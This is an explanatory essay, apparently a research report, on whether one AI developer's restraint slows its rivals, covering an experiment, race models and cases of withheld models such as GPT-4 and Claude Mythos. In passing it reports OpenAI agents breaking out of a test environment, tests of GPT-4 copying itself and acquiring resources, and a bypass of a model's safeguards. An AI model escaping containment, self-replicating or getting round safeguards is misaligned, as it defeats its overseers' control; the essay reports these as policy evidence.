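Han later helped test a version of this race on people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 participants online and based their main analysis on 338. Each participant played a company racing against one competitor. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps.

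Unsafe development also had a higher immediate payoff, earning 2.4 units instead of 1 against a safe competitor and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had taken more steps won 100 units, worth £2. But the winner could lose everything. If all its choices had been unsafe, the chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and it was proportionally lower if only some had been.

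Participants chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% (56.4% of the time) as when it was 60% (55.8%). Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose it less often at 90%. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, the share was 64.0%. How much risk people accepted in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices.

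The clearest pattern was that participants responded to their competitor's choices. Among participants who had chosen safe development in the previous round, the odds of choosing unsafe development were nearly twice as high if the competitor had just chosen it. For someone otherwise equally likely to choose either, this raises the probability of choosing unsafe development from 50% to about 65%.

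The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, a player one step further behind had about a third higher odds of making an unsafe choice, equivalent to a probability of 57% rather than 50%. This result only just reached statistical significance, and it fell short when the researchers excluded each participant's first choice. Among participants who had just chosen unsafe development themselves, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. The researchers looked for all these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

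If people respond to each other in this way, safety choices are complements, meaning one player's caution makes the other more cautious. The study's model of the game suggests that this depends on the risk. It compares four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the competitor after starting with either a safe or an unsafe choice. With a maximum risk of 90%, starting safely and then copying was the only equilibrium. At 10% and 60%, starting with an unsafe choice was an equilibrium, so a cautious player could expect a competitor to take advantage at least once.

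The stakes were a few pounds, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Every participant also faced an active competitor until the end of the race. The experiment therefore shows how people react when a competitor slows down for safety, but not what they would do if the competitor stopped.

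## Does a shared risk of disaster make rivals slow down too?

Many people who build AI fear a disaster that, unlike the setbacks in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, would hurt every developer, including the careful ones. A rival that shares this fear has its own reason to want a slower race, so it might hold back if another developer does.

In answer to a question at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why firms that would all prefer to slow down might not.

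### Two firms and a safety threshold

In that model, a firm that stops can never start again. Two months later, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) dropped this restriction in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety, which includes both research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1.

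There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm stays at or below the safety threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk can grow as the firm moves further above the threshold. Pausing there doesn't end the danger at once, because the existing models stay dangerous until safety catches up.

A firm's profit grows at rate α when it advances at full speed itself, and shrinks at a smaller rate, β, when its rival does. What the firms do depends on λ, the hazard they face if both race, converted into a single constant rate:

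| Hazard from racing | What happens in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Both firms race |
| λ between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Either both race or both keep pace with safety |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Both keep pace with safety, and racing is no longer an equilibrium |

A racing firm moves faster than safety by 1 − g. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both keep pace with safety. When the hazard is smaller than this, both are better off racing, and trust between them would not change that. The upper cutoff applies to a leading firm whose rival races whatever happens. Slowing down reduces the leader's profit growth by (1 − g)α. If the hazard is larger than that, the leader gains by slowing for a while even though its rival keeps racing.

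In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard of 0.9 falls in the middle range. Both firms would do better if both kept pace with safety, yet both may race because each expects the other to. As long as the firms can see each other's progress, a firm whose rival keeps pace with safety prefers to do the same, because pulling ahead would only make the rival race. This preference makes the problem different from a prisoner's dilemma, to which Axios compared the employees' statement.

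Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progress is faster, the hazard is greater, or firms are more patient. A developer that publishes useful safety research might therefore slow its rivals by raising g, the rate of safety progress, although in the model g is outside the firms' control. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above safety, racing by both firms can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

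### When one firm is ahead

Suppose the leader is exactly at the safety threshold and its rival is a little behind. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader slows to the speed of safety, the follower races until it catches up, and then both move at that speed. The follower closes the whole gap, as people who think restraint is pointless would expect, but this adds no risk because the follower is below the threshold until it catches up.

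A leader already above the threshold may race a little further before it pauses and waits for safety or its rival to catch up. If safety is too far behind, the leader never pauses, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and leave it exposed to the hazard for too long. The follower has a reason to hurry in this model, since a wider gap makes the leader less willing to wait.

Using the numbers above, Fudenberg and Koh calculated what happens if the leader slows down but its rival never does. The leader goes slowly until the rival draws level, then races. This is worth 0.3396 to the leader for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start, so it prefers to race from the start.

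The difference is only 1.5%. If the rival does start to slow down once it has caught up, the same formulas give slowing down a value of about 0.370 for the leader, which is 7% better than racing. In this example, a leader unsure of its rival should slow down if it thinks the chance that the rival will follow is more than about one in six.

### When firms cannot see each other

Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm hide its progress, as real developers do, for a fixed time until it deploys the new model. Until then, the new model earns nothing and creates no risk. A firm that secretly races for a period L can then gain a lead of L × (1 − g), and its rival can't close the gap if both race from then on.

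If the hazard is low, the firms don't keep pace with safety, whatever the delay, just as they don't when everything is visible. If the hazard is in the middle range, they can keep pace only if the delay is short enough. Each firm then keeps pace until it sees the other race, after which it races forever. This threat of racing works less well when the other firm has already built a large lead. If the hazard is high, the firms can keep pace whatever the delay, but when progress is hidden, racing is also an equilibrium, however great the danger.

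A developer that holds back by keeping its results secret may therefore make its rivals less willing to hold back, because they can't tell whether it is moving slowly or racing in private. Fudenberg and Koh point out that outside evaluators with access to a company's internal models could shorten the delay.

In the July model, a firm that stops does so for good. If each firm sees at once that the other has stopped, neither goes past the level at which it would want to stop if its rival's technology froze at that same level, because it knows that its rival will see it stop and stop too. Competition can still push the technology further than a firm without a serious competitor would take it. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm whose rival never got started would stop at a level of about 1.9, while two active rivals would stop somewhere between 1.9 and 3.5.

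If each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may keep going forever, and disaster becomes certain. Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens when each firm suspects that its rival is a type that never stops. If that suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because a firm that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped may wait for that news before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops. This is an argument for one firm to stop first and to do so publicly.

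### Three developers and a prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled several developers and estimated how much one of them could achieve alone. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate software engineering and ends when it surpasses top human experts in every field. Each developer has its own growing stock of compute. It spends 5% on safety research, chooses a constant share for capability research and uses the rest for customers. Its payoff is:

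payoff = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Π × p + B)

H is the hazard accumulated over the whole period, averaged over the developers, so e^(−H) is the chance of avoiding disaster. T is the number of months the developer takes, and r is its monthly discount rate. If there is no disaster, the developer has a company worth B and a chance p of also winning Π, the prize of commercial leadership. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ, so κ measures how much speed matters for winning.

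Slowing down reduces H because safety researchers have more time to learn before each new level of capability arrives. Gan calls the reduction from one more month of delay the value of a month. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for everyone, it pays to keep adding delay until the value of a month falls to r. A developer that chooses for itself demands much more. It accepts another month only if the value of a month is at least:

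Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of developers and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term is larger than r because a developer bears the full loss from waiting but counts only its own share, 1/N, of the hazard that its speed adds. The second term appears because waiting improves its rivals' chances of winning the prize. A rule common to all developers has no such term, since one of them wins the prize at any speed.

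With three developers, r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. That is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. These are the results:

| Who decides | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each developer, if speed didn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
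| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The first row is an input. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set κ so that racing developers would choose 50%. That 50% share is an assumption, though Anthropic's accounts make it plausible.

The benefit of delay also depends on a guess about how fast safety research reduces the danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two dangers. The danger from having a powerful model in use grows every month, while the danger from training a stronger one depends on how far capability advances. A slower developer spends more months with each model and still makes the same advances in capability. If safety researchers learned nothing in the extra time, slowing down would make a disaster more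 likely. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

### One developer nearly stops

Gan then held one of the three developers' research at the common rule's 0.06% of compute and let the other two respond. They cut their research from 50% of compute to 35%, and the risk of disaster fell from 75% to 57%. The common rule would have reduced it to 6%, so restraint by one developer achieved 27% of that reduction.

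In the terms of leakage, the developer withdrew about 50 points of research effort and its rivals, far from replacing them, cut another 30 between them. Leakage was about −60%. Milder restraint moved the rivals less:

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' share | Risk | Risk if rivals don't react | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | about 61% | 6% |
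| 5% | 44% | 65% | about 67% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | about 69% | 52% |

The fourth column follows from Gan's rule for averaging the hazard. A 75% risk corresponds to an accumulated hazard of 1.39, and a 6% risk to 0.06. If one developer nearly stops and the others continue as before, the average is (0.06 + 1.39 + 1.39) ÷ 3 = 0.94, which gives a risk of about 61%. So roughly 14 points of the 18-point drop in risk would come from the developer's own restraint, and only about 4 from its rivals' response.

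The rivals slow down because each now has close to a one-half chance of winning the prize instead of one third. They therefore have more to lose in a disaster, and a further gain in their odds adds proportionally less to what they already expect to win. Their hurdle falls from 8.3% to about 7.5% a month, and around these speeds that small change greatly affects how much research they choose to do.

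They don't always slow down. For a small amount of restraint, rivals respond by slowing only if:

Π ÷ B > N × (N − 2)

When the prize is smaller than this threshold, they speed up. With many developers, each has a small chance of winning, and when a competitor withdraws, a little extra speed improves that chance more than before. With two developers the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three, rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each company keeps regardless, and in Gan's example it is worth exactly three times as much. With five, it must be worth more than 15 times as much.

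There are roughly five frontier developers in 2026. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, five developers would each put 95% of their compute into capability research, the most the model allows, and the risk of disaster would be 81%. If one of them nearly stopped, the others would stay at 95%, and by the same averaging the risk would fall to about 74%. That reduction is about 9% of what a common rule would achieve, compared with 27% for three developers.

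Gan's developers also can't take over each other's chips. Each developer's compute grows at a set rate, whatever the others do. The model therefore covers whether rivals want to do more research, but not whether one developer's withdrawal frees up the compute for them to do it.

Suppose one of three developers nearly stopped, and the other two took all the research compute it gave up and spent it on capability research. Each of the two would then work as if it used 75% of its original compute. Gan's model gives a risk of 79% if all developers work at that pace, but averaging in the developer that nearly stopped brings the risk down to about 66%. This is lower than the original risk of 75%, even with the lost effort completely replaced, because two developers would be taking dangerous steps instead of three.

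### Whose models create the danger

That result depends almost entirely on Gan's decision to average the hazard over developers. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the hazard depends only on the more capable firm, so a follower's restraint doesn't directly reduce the risk, and a leader's restraint reduces it only until another firm reaches the leader's level.

The same test looks very different if the fastest developer alone determines the risk in Gan's example:

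| After one of three developers nearly stops | Risk if hazard is an average | Risk if only the fastest developer counts |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals cut research to 35% | 57% | about 70% |
| Rivals carry on at 50% | about 61% | 75% |
| Rivals take over all its research compute | about 66% | about 79% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because rivals would choose differently if they knew the risk depended on the fastest developer. But it still covers the whole range of opinion about restraint. If rivals take over everything, one developer's restraint makes the world safer under Gan's assumption and more dangerous under Fudenberg and Koh's.

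Averaging fits accidents that can happen separately at each company. When OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026, the failure was in OpenAI's systems, and a less capable developer with weak safeguards could have had a similar one. If every developer that trains a powerful model has its own chance of losing control of it, there are fewer chances for such an accident when fewer developers train these models.

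The most capable firm matters more when the danger comes from reaching a certain level of capability, because the first developer to reach it creates the danger and the next one adds little. This could happen if AI beyond some unknown point can improve itself very quickly, or if a new model can do something society has no defence against yet.

Any frontier developer could lose control of a model, but the risk is probably highest with the most advanced ones. In Gan's numbers, three-quarters of the hazard comes in the upper half of the capability range. The withdrawal of a developer that is far behind would therefore remove much less than a third of the danger over any given period.

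When several developers contribute to the risk, each also has less reason to be careful. In Gan's hurdle, this is the step from r to Nr. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) similarly explain that a race is more dangerous when the loser's systems can also cause harm, because safety becomes a public good that each side leaves to the other. So the assumption that several developers contribute to the risk makes one developer's withdrawal useful, but it also makes the race worse.

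They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely. Gan's κ has a similar role. Halving it reduces the risk among three racing developers from 75% to 49%, and doubling it raises the risk to 81%. If customers can easily switch to a model that arrives later, being first is worth less, so rivals gain less from another developer's pause.

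### More firms and more money

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how firms divide the scarce resources that capital buys between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people), while safety lowers the risk of doom. When the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so the technology arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

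If one firm withdraws and its rivals take over all its capital and chips, fewer firms share the same resources. The model then predicts less total speed and a lower risk, even though leakage of resources is 100%. This is a problem for the claim that capital makes restraint pointless. However, the model compares industries of similar firms, so it provides little evidence about cases in which the firm that leaves was the most careful one or a newcomer takes its place.

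In this model, giving each firm more money always brings the technology sooner, but whether it raises the danger depends on how many firms compete. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, extra resources can improve safety when there are few competitors, because each firm can spend on both development and safety. Above a critical number of firms, more money per firm makes disaster more likely, and firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Capital flowing from a cautious developer to its rivals could therefore increase or reduce the danger, even leaving aside how careful the rivals are.

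Firms above the critical size keep going because a disaster would hit them whether or not they took part. Dziuda told the school that they "may as well participate" and hope to win. According to the school, competitors should still slow down if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously. This prediction is more optimistic than Gan's, in which the response depends on the prize and the number of developers. In both, as in the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, the restraint has to be binding.

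*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion about nations and firms that could wait before deploying such a system. It describes a "suicide region" in which competitors deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it. The conclusions differ because a firm that falls behind in Fudenberg and Koh's models still earns profits, which it would lose in a disaster. In *Strategic Preemption*, only the winner gets the prize, and the follower faces near-certain ruin. Since a follower would have almost nothing left to lose in a disaster, racing for a small chance of surviving as the winner looks better than falling behind.

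A shared risk therefore slows only competitors that expect to do tolerably well without winning. Frontier developers today look more like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models. Several of them sell AI models at the same time, and Google and Meta would remain rich even if they never led in AI again. But the risk of a disaster may do little to slow a start-up that has hundreds of billions of dollars in compute contracts and expects to go bankrupt unless it leads.

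### Waiting to learn more

A developer can also hold back a technology it already has until it understands it better. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models this choice for two states that would both be harmed by a disaster. Their knowledge grows over time, partly by luck, and in each period a state can wait, use a safer version of the technology, or use a more powerful and riskier one.

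The lagging state's behavior depends on its abilities and on how hostile the two states are. If it is far behind or only moderately hostile, it doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If it is very hostile and fairly close, it cuts corners to get ahead. In that case, the shared risk falls if it catches up, because the state no longer needs to take chances.

For two companies with no great enmity, this suggests that a leader's pause could increase the danger by letting a follower catch up enough to be willing to deploy. Between bitter rivals, catching up could make the follower less reckless, because a state in this model can choose a more dangerous version of the technology to make up for being behind. The result for bitter rivals is nearly the opposite of that in patent race models where competition is fiercest between equals.

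Stafford and his co-authors also found that making a technology safer can lead competitors to take more risks with it, much as some drivers go faster in safer cars. So a developer that moves its researchers to safety work and gives away the results could lose part of the safety benefit. In some cases the safety improvement makes a disaster more likely overall.

In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if the developers kept their original speed. But the three developers respond by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of compute, which brings the risk back up to 66%. Over a range of larger improvements, the faster race cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk. Most of the benefit remains despite the extra investment, so free safety research still looks like a good way for a single developer to reduce the danger.

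In Gan's model, developers would slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone forcing them if they all published their capability research immediately. None could get ahead, and each would bear the whole hazard that its work added to the shared frontier. Jeremy Howard's proposal to let everyone use the leader's best model is somewhat similar, but Gan's result requires all developers to publish everything immediately. If they delay publication or keep research private, some of the racing returns.

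### How dangerous rivals think AI is

None of these models uses evidence of how a real developer reacted when another slowed down. Gan fits the numbers to a scenario, and Fudenberg and Koh choose theirs to illustrate a point. The firms in the models care only about their own profits. If the people running real firms also care about the other people a disaster would kill, pacing is easier to sustain than in the models, as Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge.

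Other simplifications could change Gan's results in either direction. The developers set their research share only once, so a rival can't watch a pause for six months before deciding. The payoff also leaves out income from customers during the takeoff period. For a company that needs revenue to pay for its compute, that income might be a stronger reason to continue than a prize years away.

The models also assume that competitors agree about the danger. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, Gan's racing developers accept another month of delay if it reduces the hazard by 1.7%, which is only about seven times the reduction required under a common rule. If one developer nearly stopped and its rivals didn't react, the risk would then fall from 25% to about 18.5%. That is fewer percentage points than in the 75% case, but a slightly larger share of the reduction a common rule would achieve.

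At lower estimates, the shared risk hardly restrains anyone. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk of a catastrophe are 5% to 10%. If the risk at full speed is 10%, the value of a month in the model is 0.63%, but a developer will wait only if that value is at least 0.75%, even when there is no prize for being first. A rival whose leaders believed the risk was 10% would therefore put more than half its compute into capability research.

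## What happened when developers held back?

Developers have held back in practice as well as in models. In nearly every known case, the developer finished training a model and then delayed or limited its release. OpenAI also paused training itself, twice, in 2026. For five models that a developer held back, the table shows how long it took another company to offer the public something comparable:

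| Model held back | Ready or announced | Comparable release by another company | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot LaMDA | May 2021 | Character.AI, September 2022 | 16 months |
| OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | Midjourney, July 2022; Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 3 to 4½ months |
| Anthropic's chatbot Claude | spring 2022 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 6 to 9 months |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | August 2022 | Google's Gemini Ultra, February 2024 | 18 months |
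| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5, April 2026 | about 3 weeks |

These gaps don't measure leakage, because most of these rivals were already building their products. The sample is also small and probably biased, because developers chose when to hold back and may have done so mainly when they had little to lose. Much of the evidence comes from the developers themselves, so a model that a company kept secret wouldn't appear in it.

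### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, on 6 April 2022. It let users in gradually from a waiting list, blocked violent and sexual images, and kept the model on its own servers so that nobody could remove the filters. But it published a paper explaining how the model worked.

In July the small company Midjourney opened its image generator to everyone. On 22 August the London start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which people could download, run on their own computers and use with the safety filter switched off. OpenAI dropped its waiting list five weeks later and credited the change to improvements in its safety systems.

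This case supports the view that restraint is pointless better than the others do. Stability AI's founder put the cost of training Stable Diffusion at about $600,000, compared with $40 million for GPT-4's final run, so many companies could have paid for it. But the academic research behind Stable Diffusion appeared in December 2021, before OpenAI had announced DALL-E 2, so OpenAI's restrictions did not create the opening for a rival. Stable Diffusion also used a component for interpreting text that OpenAI had given away in 2021, before it withheld its own product.

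If OpenAI had let anyone download DALL-E 2 in April 2022, people could have misused it then in the ways that Stability AI's openly released model allowed about four months later. Delaying that misuse was a small benefit, though the restrictions did OpenAI little harm. In October, investors rewarded Stability AI with $101 million, even though funding for start-ups was shrinking.

### Google's chatbot

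Google presented LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021. For more than a year the company let no outsiders use it, and from August 2022 it offered only narrow demonstrations to small groups. Executives worried that a chatbot that made things up would damage Google's reputation, because people relied on the company for facts. Google's restraint was therefore partly ordinary commercial caution, and a start-up without an established reputation had less reason to be cautious in this way.

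Google withheld the product but published a paper on LaMDA in January 2022. It had also lost Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had led much of its work on chatbots and left in 2021 after failing to persuade Google to release one. Their start-up, Character.AI, opened its chatbot to the public in September 2022. This is the clearest example of leakage in these cases. It began with staff leaving, and investors followed with $150 million in March 2023.

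### The first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company said that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up progress, and that it tried to be careful about demonstrating what its best models could do.

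According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, Amodei later gave a more specific reason on a podcast. He said Anthropic had feared that releasing Claude would start an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Claude followed in March 2023. By Amodei's account, Anthropic felt free to release Claude because the race had already started. Anthropic held back only as long as its rivals did, much like the strategy of starting safely and then copying the competitor in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment.

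Amodei thinks the world "probably" gained "a few months" and that Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI. He has an interest in describing the decision as both useful and a large sacrifice, but the sacrifice is plausible. Anthropic spent about three years catching up with OpenAI, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs OpenAI long running feud shaping the future of AI*, a Reuters report from June 2026. It caught up in late 2025 with a coding tool for businesses, so holding back did not ruin the company.

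### Did Claude hasten ChatGPT?

The same report contains an unconfirmed story that, if true, means Anthropic's restraint had less benefit. Four unnamed people told Reuters that OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In their account, Altman heard rumours in mid-November 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and ordered staff to get one ready as fast as possible. They released ChatGPT two weeks later. Both companies declined to comment on the rivalry between their chief executives.

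Altman may have had other reasons to hurry. A summary of The Atlantic's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* reports that he wanted both to beat competitors and to see how people would use the product, although some staff doubted it was ready. OpenAI had at least two chat projects under way before the rumours, so it would have released something before long.

If the story is true, and Anthropic would otherwise have released Claude in mid-August 2022, its restraint delayed the first widely used chatbot by about three and a half months, to the end of November, which fits Amodei's estimate. Without the rumour, ChatGPT might not have appeared until mid-March 2023, another three and a half months later. In that case, the leak would have halved the delay that Anthropic's restraint could have achieved.

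The August date is a guess, and Claude might not have caused the same excitement. Anthropic was still small and little known, and it might have struggled to serve millions of users. OpenAI was already selling software developers access to models similar to the one behind ChatGPT, but most people hadn't seen such a model on a free public website.

If the Reuters account is right, OpenAI learned that Anthropic had a chatbot but not that Anthropic was deliberately holding it back. Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts trouble when firms can't see whether a rival is slowing down or racing in private. CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, argued in 2023 that AI companies can reveal their intentions through costly signals, which are statements or actions that hurt the sender if it later backs down, but warned that others may misread them. Anthropic accepted the drawbacks of restraint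 in 2022 but didn't publicly explain its decision at the time, so rivals had little chance to recognize it as restraint.

### What ChatGPT set off

Google had kept its language model LaMDA from the public for a year and a half when OpenAI's ChatGPT appeared and gained more than a million users within days. In December 2022 Google's management reportedly declared a "code red". On 6 February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, which first ran on a version of LaMDA. Microsoft presented a chatbot for its search engine Bing the next day.

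In this episode, one developer's release made its rivals more likely to release too. Google had shown little interest in going first, so if OpenAI had waited until March, Google would probably have waited too. This is evidence that one developer's choice can change the timing of the whole field. But the evidence comes from a developer that moved first, and no rival in these cases held back because another developer had.

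Investment followed the same pattern. Generative AI companies received nearly $2 billion more a month in 2023 than in 2022. If ChatGPT caused the whole increase, each month that Anthropic's restraint delayed the boom also delayed nearly $2 billion of investment. The true figure is probably lower, because GPT-4 and other products also attracted money, and the press reported in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, that Microsoft was in talks to invest more in OpenAI.

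Much of the money went to OpenAI's rivals. Inflection, a start-up founded in 2022, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, and Musk founded xAI that year. In the autumn of 2023, Amazon promised Anthropic up to $4 billion and Google promised it up to $2 billion.

These rivals raised more because another developer had released something impressive. Before any company had a popular chatbot, all of them, including the less careful ones, found it harder to raise money. Leakage can therefore be negative, meaning that withholding an impressive product can reduce rivals' capital, at least until someone else releases a similar one. Investors also didn't punish Anthropic for waiting.

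### GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch, partly because of what it called acceleration risk. This was the danger that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad practices and bring advanced AI sooner.

The delay made GPT-4 safer in some respects. An early version answered a request for ways to kill as many people as possible with one dollar, while the released version refused. OpenAI admitted it had picked such examples to illustrate its concerns. An outside group, the Alignment Research Center, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources, and found them ineffective at it. However, it never had access to the final version, which OpenAI had improved in ways relevant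 to the test. The evaluation was therefore still incomplete when OpenAI released GPT-4, even after six months.

OpenAI also recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions and asked them how different launch plans would affect acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce it, and so would a quieter launch than GPT-3's. OpenAI published no probabilities and no estimate of the size of either effect, and called its method "still experimental". The forecasts are evidence that some skilled forecasters expected one developer's delay to matter, but they don't show how much.

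A separate analysis by OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 would most likely affect other countries by increasing demand for competitors' products there. Something close to this happened with ChatGPT, whose success brought customers and investors to other developers. OpenAI also warned that quiet launches are less effective when a new capability is easy to use. It said it had learned this from recent deployments, probably including ChatGPT, which it had introduced as a low-key research preview.

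OpenAI didn't wait the extra six months. If it had, GPT-4 would have come out in September 2023. Google's Gemini Ultra, the first model from another company with similar results, became available only in February 2024, so a rival probably would not have overtaken OpenAI during the delay. Rivals might even have taken longer without GPT-4's release, which gave them a target and showed that larger models were still improving. The delay would have cost OpenAI about six months of revenue from its best model. Because ChatGPT had already started the rush among AI developers, the delay would also have affected rivals less than it might have a year earlier.

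OpenAI also weakened its own restraint. While it was holding GPT-4 back, partly to avoid encouraging a race, it started one by releasing ChatGPT with a less capable model. Microsoft's Bing chatbot was already running on GPT-4 in February 2023, five weeks before the official launch. A developer that delays its best model may do little to slow competition if it keeps releasing others.

### Claude Mythos

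On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, and said it would not make the model generally available because of the large increase in its capabilities. Mythos was very good at finding security flaws in software. Axios reported that some of the flaws it found had gone unnoticed in widely used programs for nearly two decades.

Anthropic gave Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and seven other partners access to Claude Mythos so they could repair their systems first, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) supported the restriction because he expected such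 capabilities to spread soon.

He was right about the speed. On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, Willison noted that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had judged OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos at finding vulnerabilities, and that it was already available to the public. GPT-5.5 was also the second model, after Mythos, to complete a simulated attack on a company's network, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The simulated network had no active defences.

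OpenAI must have trained most or all of GPT-5.5 before Anthropic's announcement, since three weeks is far too short to build such a model. The model was therefore not a response to Anthropic's restraint, and no capital had to move for OpenAI to build it. AISI thought that skill at cyberattacks was increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, any developer close behind in general capability will soon have the same skill, whether or not it tries to.

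OpenAI had matched the early April version of Mythos, but Anthropic kept improving the model while withholding it. In later tests by AISI, a newer version completed the same simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the newer Mythos also completed a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

Anthropic's restraint gave defenders a head start of about three weeks before a comparable model was on general release. That is little time to repair operating systems and web browsers that billions of people use, although the companies responsible for many of them had early access. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April, attackers could have used it immediately. The head start didn't depend on slowing OpenAI down.

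Anthropic released a model of this class to the general public on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). It blocked this version, Fable 5, from cybersecurity tasks and passed such requests to an older model (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Vetted users could get the same model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5. Anthropic thus kept the most dangerous abilities from the public while selling the rest, which gives up much less revenue than keeping a whole model private.

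Three days after the release, the United States government used export controls to shut down both models, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #173*. The government said somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The shutdown kept one developer's newest models off the market for 18 days against the developer's will, so it was not a case of unilateral caution.

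The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus regards such withholding as marketing. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he summed up the routine as "scare, hype, release" and traced it to GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI declined to release in full in February 2019. Some of the people behind that decision, including Amodei, later founded Anthropic. Two computer science graduates built a copy of GPT-2 that August with about $50,000 of computing, and OpenAI released the full model in November.

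Marcus is right that release followed both times and that withholding a model can attract attention. But AISI's tests independently confirmed that Mythos had unusual abilities, so the warning was not only hype. His criticism matters more for estimating the cost of restraint, because if holding a model back brings publicity and paying partners, we can learn little from this case about whether a developer would accept a large loss.

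### OpenAI's training pauses

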